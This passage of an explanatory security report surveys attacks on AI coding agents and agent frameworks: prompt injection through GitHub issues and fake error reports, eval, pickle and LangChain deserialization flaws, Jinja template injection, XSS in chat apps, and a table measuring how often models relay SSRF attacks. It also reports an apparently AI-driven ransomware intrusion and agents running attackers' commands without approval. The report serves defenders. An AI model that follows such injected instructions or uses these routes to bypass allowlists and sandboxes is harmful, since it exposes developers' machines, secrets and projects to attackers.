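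3. The agent runs the attacker's command in the terminal, again without asking.

Both are demonstrations, and the study reports no use against real victims. When the researchers told the vendors, someone else had already reported each flaw. The study doesn't report what the vendors changed. An agent could ask the developer before any edit to these files, but the agent's makers would have to know which files other programs act on, and every new tool can add another. The same kind of file can also carry an attack out of a sandbox if a program outside reads what the agent wrote inside.

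### Issues and error reports

An issue is a message on a project's public page, usually a bug report or a request. On most public projects anyone can write one, so an attacker doesn't need control over the code. The danger increases when an agent reads issues automatically. GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, has a service that starts a temporary machine, called a runner, when something happens in a repository, for example to test a change. Many projects now put an agent on the runner to sort incoming issues. Microsoft (2026) points out that engineers designed these workflows for deterministic automation, such as running tests, and that when an agent is involved, natural language can act as an instruction. The runner may also hold credentials that let it change the project or publish a new version.

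Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked three coding agents and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with default settings, so the vendors could not attribute the results to careless users.

Anthropic's GitHub version of Claude Code had 23 checks to stop command injection. The checks treated one option of git, the program that tracks versions of code, as harmless text. Git read that text as the path of a program to start, which let Meged execute code on the runner. Anthropic then removed the agent's shell access, but Meged got secrets out through read commands that the agent approved automatically. A third route used Hugging Face, a public site for AI models. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable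 to malicious GitHub issues* explains that the agent encoded the stolen data in requests to a repository the attacker controlled. Hugging Face's public download counters then revealed the data. Only the first of the three flaws let an attacker run code of their choice, although a stolen token can be enough to change a project.

Microsoft also found a way to get secrets out of Claude Code's GitHub version. Anthropic had kept the runner's secrets out of the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection. Linux also makes a program's environment available as a file, so the tool could open that file and read the project's Anthropic key.

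Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had a very similar weakness. Google removed secrets from the environment of each new process, but the process could still read them from its parent. Google gave the finding the maximum severity score of 10 and, Witts reports, redesigned how the agent decides what to trust. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an April advisory with the same score, appears to cover the same redesign. According to the advisory text in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, earlier versions automatically trusted the project folder when they ran with no user present, and loaded configuration and environment variables from it. Google ended this automatic trust even though the change could break existing workflows.

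The attack on Codex used an issue to plant a file that the agent trusted. OpenAI ran the agent twice in the same folder to find duplicate issues, and the second run had more privileges than the first. Meged's issue got the first run to write a file of instructions for agents, and the second run loaded it as trusted. OpenAI has since split the work into isolated jobs.

All three vendors have patched the flaws that Meged reported. But Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, and patching the agent doesn't help much if the project's workflow still gives it more access than it needs.

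Fake error reports can also make an agent run hostile code on a developer's own machine. Sentry collects crash reports from running software. Websites that use it contain a public key so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and anyone who copies the key can send a fake one. The security company Tenet used fake reports to attack developers' agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the fake report includes a command formatted to look like Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks the agent to fix open errors, it fetches the report through MCP and runs the command with the developer's privileges.

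Tenet reports that this worked 85% of the time across agents including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent it. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a fake report, but this doesn't show how many of them let an agent read their reports. It is unclear where Tenet ran some of its tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports more than 100 real-world targets, while Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports more than 100 agents "in controlled testing" but also says that agents at organisations as large as a Fortune 500 company executed the code. Tenet sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in its argument that the attack can now be caught only in the running agent.

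The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific piece of text. Like LangChain's early checks, the filter is weak because an attacker can write the command differently. But Sentry has a point about the cause, because a service that accepts crash reports from strangers' browsers can't easily tell which crashes are real. An agent connected to a helpdesk would face the same problem. The press coverage mentions no change to the agents.

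### How widespread are the weaknesses?

*Takedown* is the most useful source on this because it applied the same tests to eight widely used agents, four VS Code extensions and four with their own editors. It doesn't name the agents, since some vendors were still dealing with the reports. The researchers recorded the messages between each agent and its model, sent prompts to trigger each tool, and reverse-engineered the software where they could. Two agents ran partly on the vendor's servers, and the researchers could only observe how that part behaved.

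All eight agents had at least one way for an outsider's text to reach the model. The researchers reported 15 security issues and combined them into complete attacks. They ran commands of their choice on five agents and used four to steal files from anywhere on the machine. Neither kind of attack needed the user's approval, but the user first had to do something ordinary, such as fetching a web page or opening a project.

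Many problems came from permissive rules. Three agents read files outside the project without asking. One also wrote files there, so an attacker could have added a script that runs whenever the user logs in. Other problems were programming errors. Several agents kept a list of harmless commands they could run without approval, and one checked only whether an allowed command appeared somewhere in the line. An attacker could put the allowed command in a comment, which the shell ignores, and run something else. Other agents missed a line break or a special character that starts a second command.

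Some gaps arose because it was unclear whether the agent's developer or the model provider should do the checking. Anthropic's API did not check that the tool a model requested was one the agent had offered, whereas the APIs for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models did. An agent that relied on the model provider for this check could run a tool that its user had switched off.

By publication, vendors had fixed two of the issues and assigned them CVE numbers. They classed some other findings as intended behaviour, largely because the attacks begin with an action by the user. That reasoning seems too narrow, because those actions include searching the web and downloading a repository. The study shows that the attacks could work on 2025 versions. Its main limits are its age and the lack of success rates.

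Later work mostly confirms the diagnosis in *Takedown*. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies from a search that ran to August 2026 and identified 21 threats. They conclude that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement and deal with one threat at a time. One agent in *Takedown* let the model decide when to ask for approval, and a file name was enough to defeat that safeguard. The AI Now attack suggests that newer models had not solved the problem by mid-2026. The way people use agents has changed since *Takedown*, which looked at agents on a developer's machine, where someone might notice a strange command. Meged's attacks took place at L4, where nobody was watching.

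### Have criminals used these attacks?

The cases above are all the work of researchers. Aikido, a security company that described attacks through GitHub issues before Novee did, calls its attack chain "already present in real workflows", which means that projects have vulnerable setups, not that anyone has exploited them. Tenet's 2,388 organisations and Novee's 100 repositories are also counts of exposure.

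There have also been real attacks. As the first section described, an attacker got instructions to wipe users' machines into a release of Amazon Q, but the instructions failed to run. In early 2026, an AI bot called hackerbot-claw attacked GitHub builds in several projects. VPNCentral's *Hackerbot-Claw Bot Attacks* lists poisoning project documents to influence AI tools among the bot's techniques, but the brief account doesn't say whether any of the poisoned documents worked. The token theft it describes used a workflow setting that gave outside contributors' code access to secrets, and didn't depend on a coding agent.

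The clearest real case involved Cline, another coding agent, in February 2026. A prompt injection in a GitHub issue reached a Claude-based agent that sorted the project's incoming issues. The attack led to the theft of credentials for publishing the software, and an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, ended up on developers' machines. Meged used the same route through an issue.

Other attacks may have gone unnoticed. The Next Web reports that Tenet's attack got past firewalls and the software that monitors companies' computers, because the agent had permission to take every step.

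## How do deserialization and eval calls turn model output into code?

An agent can run an attacker's code even if its developer never gave it a shell or an interpreter. Most developers build agents on a framework, a library that handles prompts, tool calls and memory. The framework constantly turns text back into numbers, lists and objects, and some of the functions that do this can also run code. An attacker only needs to influence a tool argument or a saved message that reaches one of these functions.

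### Reading a value or working out an expression

Suppose a tool expects a whole number and the model supplies the text `5`. A parser for whole numbers returns the number five. If the model supplies `2 + 3`, the parser reports an error because the text isn't a single whole number. Python's `eval` returns five in both cases because it evaluates the text as an expression.

`eval` also runs function calls. Given `len("abc")`, it calls `len`, which counts the letters, and returns 3. It would call a function that deletes files in the same way, and the files would be gone before the program checked whether the result was a number.

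JSON, the usual format for tool calls, has no notation for calling a function, so a correct JSON parser only builds data such as text, numbers and lists. Developers are tempted to use `eval` instead because models sometimes write slightly invalid JSON. For example, `eval` accepts a list of strings in single quotation marks, which is valid Python but invalid JSON. Python's `literal_eval` also accepts that list but rejects function calls, so developers rarely have a good reason to use `eval` here.

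### A tool argument that the server evaluates

vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, contained such a shortcut. A model writes a tool call as text, in a notation that differs between models, and vLLM has parsers to turn the text into structured data. One of these, for the programming model Qwen3-Coder, converted each argument to the type given in the tool's description. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, a value that was no standard type and that the parser couldn't decode as JSON went to `eval`.

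OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a database copy of the project's advisory, lists three conditions: the server's operator must have enabled tool calling, the operator must have chosen this parser, and the argument's type must be missing or unrecognised. (CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025) dates the original advisory to 21 August 2025.) The attacker also needs a login and has to get the model to pass their code as an argument. Callers of services like this usually send the tool descriptions with the prompt, so an attacker with a login could probably leave out the type themselves. The code then runs on the model server, which may have many other users.

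Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important but not critical, because the attacker needs valid credentials. That is reasonable if the attacker contacts the server directly. But many applications log in to a model server with their own credentials and send it documents from strangers. If one of those documents contained a successful prompt injection, the stranger might not need a login.

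### A hotel search that runs Python

In *When Prompts Become Shells*, Microsoft (2026) describes a similar flaw in Semantic Kernel, its own agent framework. The researchers built a demonstration agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model made a tool call with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel's in-memory store, which held the hotel records, inserted that word into a Python expression that compared a record's city with 'Paris', then ran the expression with `eval`.

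A city name containing a quotation mark could end the quoted text early, so Python read the rest of the name as code. The researchers used a single prompt to open the calculator on the machine running the agent, a common harmless way to prove code execution. The attack required a way to inject a prompt and an agent whose search tool used this store with its default filter.

Semantic Kernel's developers had expected such attempts and added three protections. The text had to be a single expression defining a small function, it could not contain any name on a list of dangerous names, and it ran without Python's built-in functions. The researchers' attack was a valid expression, and the names it used were missing from the list. It avoided the built-in functions by starting from an ordinary Python value and following the links that Python keeps between classes until it reached a function that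 runs shell commands.

### Why forbidding words fails

A list of forbidden names works only if it covers every route to a dangerous function. Python has many such routes, as LangChain's developers found with PALChain.

Microsoft's fix checks the structure of the expression instead. Python turns an expression into a tree before running it. The tree for `2 + 3` has an addition at the top and two numbers below it, while the tree for `len("abc")` has a function call at the top. A checker that permits only numbers, text, arithmetic and comparisons will reject `len("abc")` because it contains a call. It will also reject calls to functions that nobody thought to forbid, because calling any function puts a call in the tree.

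The hotel filter needs a slightly larger grammar because it has to read each record's city field. Python uses the same notation to read a field and to follow links between classes, so Microsoft still forbids certain attributes, in addition to allowing only listed constructions and function calls. It also lets the expression refer to only one name, the record itself. The list of forbidden attributes is the check most likely to have gaps, but an attacker who found one would still have to get past the others.

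It would be simpler to compare each record's city with the model's text in ordinary code, without an expression. A quotation mark in that text would then be just another character.

A library meant for calculations also doesn't necessarily have a restricted grammar. LangChain's move to numexpr, one such library, failed for this reason. Ma and colleagues describe a similar flaw in Langroid, another agent framework, which passed the model's expression to the evaluation function of pandas, a data-analysis library. This could allow arbitrary commands to run.

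### Code that Windows runs later

Microsoft's other flaw came from a file-copying function rather than a call to `eval`. The .NET version of Semantic Kernel can send the model's Python to an isolated cloud sandbox, and a helper function copies files from the sandbox to the agent's machine. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. An injected prompt could make the agent create a script in the sandbox and copy it to the Windows folder whose programs start when a user signs in. Windows would then run the script outside the sandbox at the next sign-in.

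Microsoft removed the marking, so the model can no longer call the function. It also added a check on the destination when developers call the function from their own code. In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function had let the model copy files such as login keys into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar protections to that function, but developers have to switch them on.

### How loading a saved object can call a function

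Programs often need to save an object (serialization) and rebuild it later (deserialization). Python's own format for this is pickle. An agent might, for example, use pickle to save its conversation history, in which every message has a date.

1. When the agent saves the history, pickle can't just copy the date object from memory, because the copy would mean nothing to a program started later. It writes down how to rebuild the object, using the name of the date class and the values the class needs.
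2. The saved file is therefore a series of instructions, such as "make a list", "find this name in this module" and "call it with these values".
3. When the agent loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order. For each date, it finds the date class and calls it.
4. Python's standard loader doesn't restrict which function an instruction can name. If an attacker wrote the file, it can name one that runs shell commands, and Python calls that function during loading.

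Checking the loaded object is no protection, since the attacker's function has already run by the time the program receives it.

Pickle attacks usually arrive in a file rather than in a model's reply. Ma and colleagues cite a model-file flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used model library. Formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing a model's numbers and their layout, with no instructions to call anything.

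JSON is safe in the same way until a framework gives some of the data a special meaning. A framework that saves objects as JSON needs a way to mark them. It might reserve one field name and treat any group of fields containing it as an object, with the class and its starting values in the other fields. The JSON parser still only builds data, but the framework's loader then creates an object of the class specified in that data, which runs the class's code.

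### LangChain's reserved field

LangChain used this convention, with `lc` as the reserved field name. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory, traces the flaw to the functions that save data. Those functions did not escape (mark as plain data) ordinary data that contained an `lc` field, so when LangChain loaded the saved text, it treated the attacker's fields as one of its own objects.

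An attacker could use this to request a secret, because LangChain had an object type that stood for a password or key, and the loader filled it in from the environment by default. The attacker could also create objects of any suitable class in three groups of LangChain code and choose their starting values. Some of those classes contact a network address or open a file as soon as the program creates an object.

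The attacker's data most often arrives in the extra fields of a model's reply, which a prompt injection can influence. LangChain's streaming and message-history functions saved and reloaded such data internally, so a developer could be vulnerable without calling the loader directly. The advisory also lists untrusted documents, cached replies and shared prompts from LangChain's public hub as sources of such data.

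Accounts of the damage differ. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes the consequence as arbitrary code execution, while the project's advisory demonstrates only the theft of a secret and notes that LangChain already refused classes outside its three groups. The severity score, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists as 9.3 out of 10, fits the advisory better. The advisory's breakdown of the score rates the loss of confidential data as high, changes to data as low and disruption as nil, but an attacker who could run any code could change and disrupt a great deal. Red Hat may have had templates in mind, since the advisory warns that one template format can run Python and the fix blocks that format by default.

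### Langflow's code check

Langflow, a program for building agents, lets users write their own components in Python, and its server has an endpoint that checks this code for errors. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025) found that the check passed the function definitions in the code to `exec`, and that anyone who could reach the server could use the endpoint without logging in. An attacker therefore needed neither a prompt nor a model to run code on the server.

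When Python defines a function, it evaluates some parts of the definition immediately. It doesn't run the code inside the function, which may be why the check seemed safe. But if an argument has the default value `2 + 3`, Python computes five as it defines the function, even if nothing ever calls it. An attacker could put a harmful call in the same place. Decorators, which are expressions attached to a function to change its behaviour, allowed the same attack.

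Langflow's developers put the address behind a login in version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025. At the time, Sunkavally counted more than 500 Langflow servers exposed to the internet. He also questioned several earlier reports of code execution in Langflow, because it lets every logged-in user run Python by design and has no sandbox, so by his reasoning the flaw in this case was the missing login.

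Attackers soon exploited the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025, according to Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025). GCVE's vulnerability record (2025) shows exploitation attempts against honeypots, decoy servers that log attacks, as late as 22 July 2026, almost 16 months after the fix.

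*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes two intrusions that the security company Sysdig observed, both through the flaw. Sysdig believes that the attacker, which it calls JadePuffer, is an AI agent working for a human operator. In the first intrusion, JadePuffer stole credentials and attacked a connected database for ransom. It later returned with ransomware aimed at AI model files, and took under six minutes to work out how to get from Langflow's container to the host machine.

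The server may have been a decoy, although SecurityWeek's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow* describes the victim as an organisation. Clark mentions text that someone had planted for the attacker to read, and the same server was still vulnerable after Sysdig published its first report. Even so, the intrusions show that a ransomware operator was using the flaw in 2026. GCVE's record doesn't settle whether there were other victims, because it lists ransomware use as "Known" in one place and "Unknown" in another.

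The call to `exec` remained after the login was added. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* describes a newer flaw, CVE-2026-0770, at the same web address. According to CraftedSignal, which collects security notices, outsiders could get past the login because another address in a default installation gave administrator access to anyone who requested it. Resecurity reports more than 220 attempts to exploit the newer flaw, from 64 internet addresses, between 27 June 2026 and 21 July, when CISA listed it.

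Langflow 1.10.1 replaced `exec` with a step that checks for syntax errors by compiling the code without running it. Its developers also added a test to confirm that default values no longer run during the check. Resecurity lists versions up to 1.7.3 as vulnerable, but CraftedSignal also lists default installations up to 1.10.0, so 1.10.1 is the safer minimum.

### When the model's output was needed

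| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity | Did the attack need the model's output? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 | 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 | 8.8 | Yes | OSV |
| Semantic Kernel for Python, CVE-2026-26030 | Before 1.39.4 | Critical | Yes | Microsoft |
| Semantic Kernel for .NET, CVE-2026-25592 | Before 1.71.0 | Critical | Yes | Microsoft |
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | langchain-core before 0.3.81, and from 1.0.0 to before 1.2.5 | 9.3 | Usually, but other untrusted data could also work | GCVE |
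| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Before 1.3.0 | 9.8 | No, a network request was enough | GCVE |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0770 | 0.0.31 to 1.7.3 | 9.8 | No, a network request was enough | Resecurity |

A safer model might not have passed on the code in the vLLM and Semantic Kernel attacks, although Microsoft warns against treating a model as a security boundary. In the Langflow attack, the model's behaviour made no difference, and a prompt-injection filter would not have received the request.

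### Comparing the fixes

Removing the evaluator is the most reliable of these fixes because it doesn't depend on who sends the text or how they word it. Langflow's developers restricted access to `exec` in 2025 and had to remove the call a year later, which is a good argument for removing evaluators early. They couldn't remove every such call because Langflow exists partly to run its users' code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* describes another way to run code without logging in, through workflows that their owners had made public.

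Schemas, which specify the type and permitted values of each field, help only if they are narrow enough. In vLLM, a recognised type for every argument would have kept the text from reaching `eval`. In the hotel agent, a schema that required the city to be text would still have accepted the attacker's code, but a list of known cities would have stopped it. The destination in the .NET flaw was also valid text, and Microsoft's fix compares it with a list of permitted folders.

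A list of permitted classes has to be short. LangChain effectively had such a list before the fix, but it covered three large groups of code. By default, the patched loader accepts only listed classes from LangChain's core package and no longer fills in secrets from the environment. These changes can break existing programs, which must now name any other classes they need. Even a short list only limits which classes an attacker can use, so developers still have to check what each listed class does when the program creates an instance of it.

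Signing saved files is a good defence when an attacker might alter or replace them. The program computes a signature from the file's contents and a secret key, and refuses to load a file whose signature doesn't match. This would protect the pickled conversation history if someone changed it on disk. It would not have stopped the LangChain attack through a model's reply, because the application itself saved the attacker's fields and would have signed them too.

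## How can templates and displayed answers run code?

A program can run an attacker's code while only formatting text. Agents use templates to assemble prompts, emails and reports, and they show the model's answers in a browser or a desktop window. Template engines and browsers both act on instructions in the text they process, so code in hostile text can run on the server or on the reader's computer.

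### Filling in a template or writing one

A template is text with gaps for values. In Jinja, a widely used template engine for Python, double curly braces mark the gaps, so the spreadsheet company from the first section might greet its customers with `Dear {{ name }}`. Jinja compiles the template into a small program, runs that program with a customer's name as the value, and returns the finished text.

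Suppose a customer gives their name as `{{ 2 + 3 }}`. If the company's code passes the name as a value, the email begins "Dear {{ 2 + 3 }}", which looks odd but is harmless, because Jinja doesn't run code inside values. If the code joins the name to the greeting first and compiles the result, Jinja treats the customer's text as code, does the sum and writes "Dear 5". Security engineers call this server-side template injection.

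The flaw is older than AI agents. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 476 vulnerabilities of this type in many kinds of software, including one from 2023 in Kimai, a time-tracking program that let users upload a malicious template.

### From a sum to a shell command

Jinja expressions can also read an object's attributes and call its methods. An attacker can therefore follow the links between Python's classes to a shell function, as in the hotel-search attack on Semantic Kernel. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, trace how this happens in an agent, using a flaw that Liu and colleagues had found:

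1. The attacker sends a prompt that leads the model to include a template expression in its reply.
2. The application compiles the reply as a Jinja template. It should have passed the reply as a value to a template of its own.
3. Jinja evaluates the expression, which starts from an empty piece of text and follows the links between classes to an operating-system function.
4. The command runs with the application's permissions, and its output appears in the finished text.

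AutoGPT, the open-source agent from the first section, had a similar flaw that attackers could exploit without involving the model. NVD's *CVE-2025-1040 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, traces it to the component AgentOutputBlock, which passed users' format strings to Jinja without adequate protection. This allowed an attacker to run commands on the host. The flaw affected versions up to 0.3.4 and was fixed in version 0.4.0.

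A format string is a template, so AutoGPT's developers couldn't simply have passed it as a value. Software that lets users write templates has to restrict what those templates can do.

### What a template sandbox removes

Jinja has a restricted mode for this purpose, which can intercept attribute lookups and method calls, according to Jinja's *Sandbox*. By default, it blocks any attribute whose name starts with an underscore, including those that link classes, as well as certain other Python internals. A stricter version also stops templates from changing lists and dictionaries. Unlike the operating-system sandboxes in a later section, the restricted mode doesn't separate the template from the application, so a template that escapes has the application's full access.

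Templates can still call ordinary functions and methods unless the developer has marked them as unsafe. If the developer passes in a customer object with a method that deletes the account, a template can call that method without escaping the sandbox. Jinja's documentation therefore advises passing only the data a template needs. The application also needs its own limits on memory and processor time, because a short template can produce an enormous amount of text.

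The sandbox has needed repeated fixes. NVIDIA's *Security*, part of the documentation for its dataset tool Data Designer, lists four past escapes, all involving closely related Python methods for formatting text. These methods can look up attributes while filling gaps in a piece of text, which gives an attacker a second way to follow links between classes.

The first escape (CVE-2016-10745) used `format`, and the second (CVE-2019-10906) used the similar method `format_map`. Jinja's developers made the sandbox catch calls to `format`, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-56326* (2024) describes a third escape, in which a template could get past the check by referring to the method indirectly. NVD's *CVE-2025-27516 Detail* describes the fourth, in which a template obtained the unprotected method through `attr`, one of Jinja's filters for processing values. Version 3.1.6 fixed the fourth escape. The third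 and fourth escapes both required the attacker to control the template's content, so an application that only passed untrusted text as values was not exposed to them.

NVIDIA's Data Designer goes further in its default mode. It converts all values to plain data before a template can use them, permits only a short list of filters, and removes nested loops and macros (reusable pieces of template). It also rejects templates whose syntax tree has more than 600 parts. The conversion alone would not have stopped the 2025 escape, because even plain text has a `format` method in Python. The filter list blocks that escape by excluding `attr`. Under these restrictions, templates can do little more than fill in blanks, which seems a reasonable tradeoff when strangers submit them.

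### Templates inside model files

Language models take conversations in a particular layout, with marks showing who wrote each message, and many downloaded model files include a chat template that produces this layout. A hostile template can run code if the software that loads the model compiles the template, even when the file format avoids pickle's problem.

llama-cpp-python, a library for running models from Python, did this without a sandbox. As OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) explains, the library used the file's template if the developer hadn't chosen a chat format and the library didn't recognise the template as a common one. An attacker could therefore publish a working model with a hostile template, which ran when a victim loaded the model and sent it a message. The message could be entirely innocent. The researcher who reported the flaw showed this with a modified copy of a small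 Qwen model. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions from 0.2.30 until the fix in 0.2.72.

The same mistake appeared almost two years later in SGLang, a program for running models on a server. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it in April 2026 as CVE-2026-5760. The hostile template ran when a request reached the function that sorts documents by relevance. CERT/CC got no response from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so 0.5.11 probably contains a fix.

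CERT/CC recommends Jinja's stricter sandbox and expects it to prevent arbitrary Python code from running. That expectation is too confident given the four earlier escapes, and a server would at least need Jinja 3.1.6 as well.

### Expressions in a workflow builder

n8n is a program for building automated workflows, including ones that contain AI agents. Its users write expressions in a workflow's fields, for instance to insert a name from an earlier step, so n8n has to evaluate text from its users. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* describes a critical flaw in the isolation around those expressions. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could run any code with n8n's own permissions. n8n fixed it in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0.

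CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026, and GCVE lists it as successfully exploited on that basis. As with Jinja, one fix wasn't enough, and n8n's *Security Advisory* reports further ways to escape the expression system, patched in versions 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2.

A separate n8n flaw let visitors to a web form run expressions without logging in, because n8n could evaluate text again after inserting their input. In the example from OSV's *GHSA-75g8-rv7v-32f7* (2026), a form thanks a visitor by name. n8n first inserted the name as a value, which was safe. But if the field began with an equals sign, n8n evaluated the finished text a second time and ran any expression in the name.

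n8n rated this flaw as high and not critical, because the equals sign has no practical use there and the attacker would need a separate sandbox escape to run commands. The lower rating is fair for an up-to-date server. A server that had missed the earlier patches had both flaws at once.

### When a browser runs the answer

Web pages are written in HTML, which can contain scripts as well as text. Chat applications often ask models for Markdown, a simpler notation for headings, links and images, and convert it to HTML for display. If an application inserts the model's answer into the page without making it safe, the browser runs any script in the answer as if it were the site's own code, which is called cross-site scripting (XSS).

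Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on DeepSeek's chatbot that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in 2024. The prompt contained an encoded script and asked the model to decode it. A filter that checked the prompt for scripts would have missed it. The model replied with the decoded script, the chat page inserted it as HTML, and the script could read the user's login token and cookies.

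An attacker who does this in their own chat only attacks themselves. To reach someone else, they need the hostile text to enter the victim's conversation, perhaps through a web page that the agent reads, or they need the application to save the answer and show it to another person. A support agent's ticket summaries could be saved and shown this way.

The script runs in the reader's browser, which may be on a different machine from the agent. It can't open the agent's files or use its shell, but it can usually do what the reader can do on that website, such as read past conversations or send requests under the reader's login. If an administrator opens the ticket, the script may gain more power over the website than the agent had. The browser normally blocks the script from accessing files on the reader's computer.

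### When the page is a desktop application

Some desktop applications are web pages in their own window, and they can give the page's code access to the operating system. NVD's *CVE-2026-32626 Detail* describes a flaw in AnythingLLM Desktop, an application for chatting with a model about one's documents. AnythingLLM Desktop used Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications from web pages, with insecure settings. A script in an answer could therefore run code on the user's computer in versions up to 1.11.1. The attack worked with the default settings, and the user only had to chat as usual.

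According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32626*, AnythingLLM cleaned past messages with DOMPurify, a library that removes scripts from HTML, but didn't clean an answer while it was still arriving. It also inserted an image's description into the page without escaping it. An answer that was harmless in the chat history could therefore be dangerous when it first appeared.

Lobe Chat, another chat application, could display drawings in an answer using SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. Debian's *CVE-2025-59417* explains that the application inserted these drawings directly into the page. Versions before 1.129.4 have the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59417* (2025) reports that a script in a drawing could run code on the user's machine, and that the script could come from a compromised MCP server or a web page containing a prompt injection. Someone who used the desktop version only to ask about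 web pages could be attacked this way, even with no shell tool installed.

### How often do models pass the attack on?

Every attack through a model's reply depends on the model producing the hostile text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss eight classes of web flaw that an attacker might reach through a model, including template injection, XSS and database injection. Five have documented cases, and the other three are scenarios they built by analogy. They measured only server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker can't reach. Their measurements show how readily models pass an attacker's text to a function that acts on it, although this flaw isn't code execution.

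The test application, TicketOracle, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address, and the same machine has an administration page that outsiders can't reach. In four direct attacks, the attacker asked the model to check whether a service was running, to read the user list, to change data, or to make a change that returned no visible result. In a fifth attack, a concert review contained the attacker's instructions, and an innocent user asked about the concert. The table shows successes out of ten trials in April 2026. The hardened prompt listed permitted addresses and included an instruction to refuse all others.

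| Model | Service check | User list | Visible change | Invisible change | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
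| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary prompt, 143 of the 280 direct attempts succeeded, but this average is a poor guide to any one model. GPT-oss, for example, never revealed the user list but made the visible change every time. The ten trials also ran consecutively in a single conversation, so they weren't independent. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words as the requests repeated, and a model that had complied once may have been more likely to do so again.

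The hardened prompt was the only defence tested. It stopped every direct attack on all seven models, but Llama followed the planted review more often than before. Hardening may not have caused that increase, because the review now also claimed that someone had added the administration page to the permitted addresses. The result shows the weakness of keeping such a list in the prompt, where an attacker can contradict it with planted text. As with TaskWeaver, an ordinary check in the tool's code would have been safer.

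Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reach much the same conclusion and recommend checks in the application and limits on network access, but they didn't test either. For XSS, they recommend encoding or sanitising the answer. For template injection, their only specific advice is to tell the model not to write template syntax, which leaves the dangerous call in place.

### Which remedy fits which flaw?

Developers can prevent template injection by writing fixed templates themselves and inserting text from users or models only as values. The application must also avoid evaluating the finished text again, which n8n's form failed to do. If a template has to come from outside, the next best choice is to run it in a sandbox. Someone loading an unfamiliar model can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing the chat format themselves. In llama-cpp-python, doing so made the library ignore the template in the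 model file.

A fixed template does not prevent XSS. Jinja produces text and doesn't interpret JavaScript, the language of most web scripts, so a script can pass through it as an ordinary value. The usual remedy is escaping, or output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes that the browser displays as text. In HTML, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser displays the script's text instead of running it.

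The right form of escaping depends on where the text goes. Inside an image description, for example, the application must also escape quotation marks, because one can end the description early and start a new instruction. HTML escaping doesn't prevent template injection, because curly braces and plus signs have no special meaning in HTML.

When an application needs to display headings and links, sanitising the HTML is better than escaping all of it, which would show the reader raw HTML. A sanitiser such as DOMPurify keeps the permitted elements and removes scripts. It should run after the conversion from Markdown, on the HTML that the browser will receive, wherever the application displays answers, including answers that are still arriving. For drawings like Lobe Chat's, the application could load the SVG as an image file, because browsers don't run scripts in images loaded that way.

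A content security policy is a useful second barrier. The website sends the browser a list of allowed sources for scripts, and with a strict policy the browser refuses to run a script that someone has inserted into the page. Many sites weaken their policy to keep older code working, and even a strict one doesn't stop a misleading link or a fake login form. It also has no effect on a template that has already run on the server. A desktop application also needs to keep the page's scripts away from operating-system functions, so that an inserted script that still runs can't take over the computer.

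## Is writing code riskier than making structured tool calls?

Writing code is riskier if the interpreter can reach more than a set of structured tools could, and it usually can. If the generated code can call only the functions those tools would have offered, most of the extra risk disappears. This conclusion is based on how the two designs work, because no study has cleanly measured how the choice between them affects an agent's security.

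### The spreadsheet task in both designs

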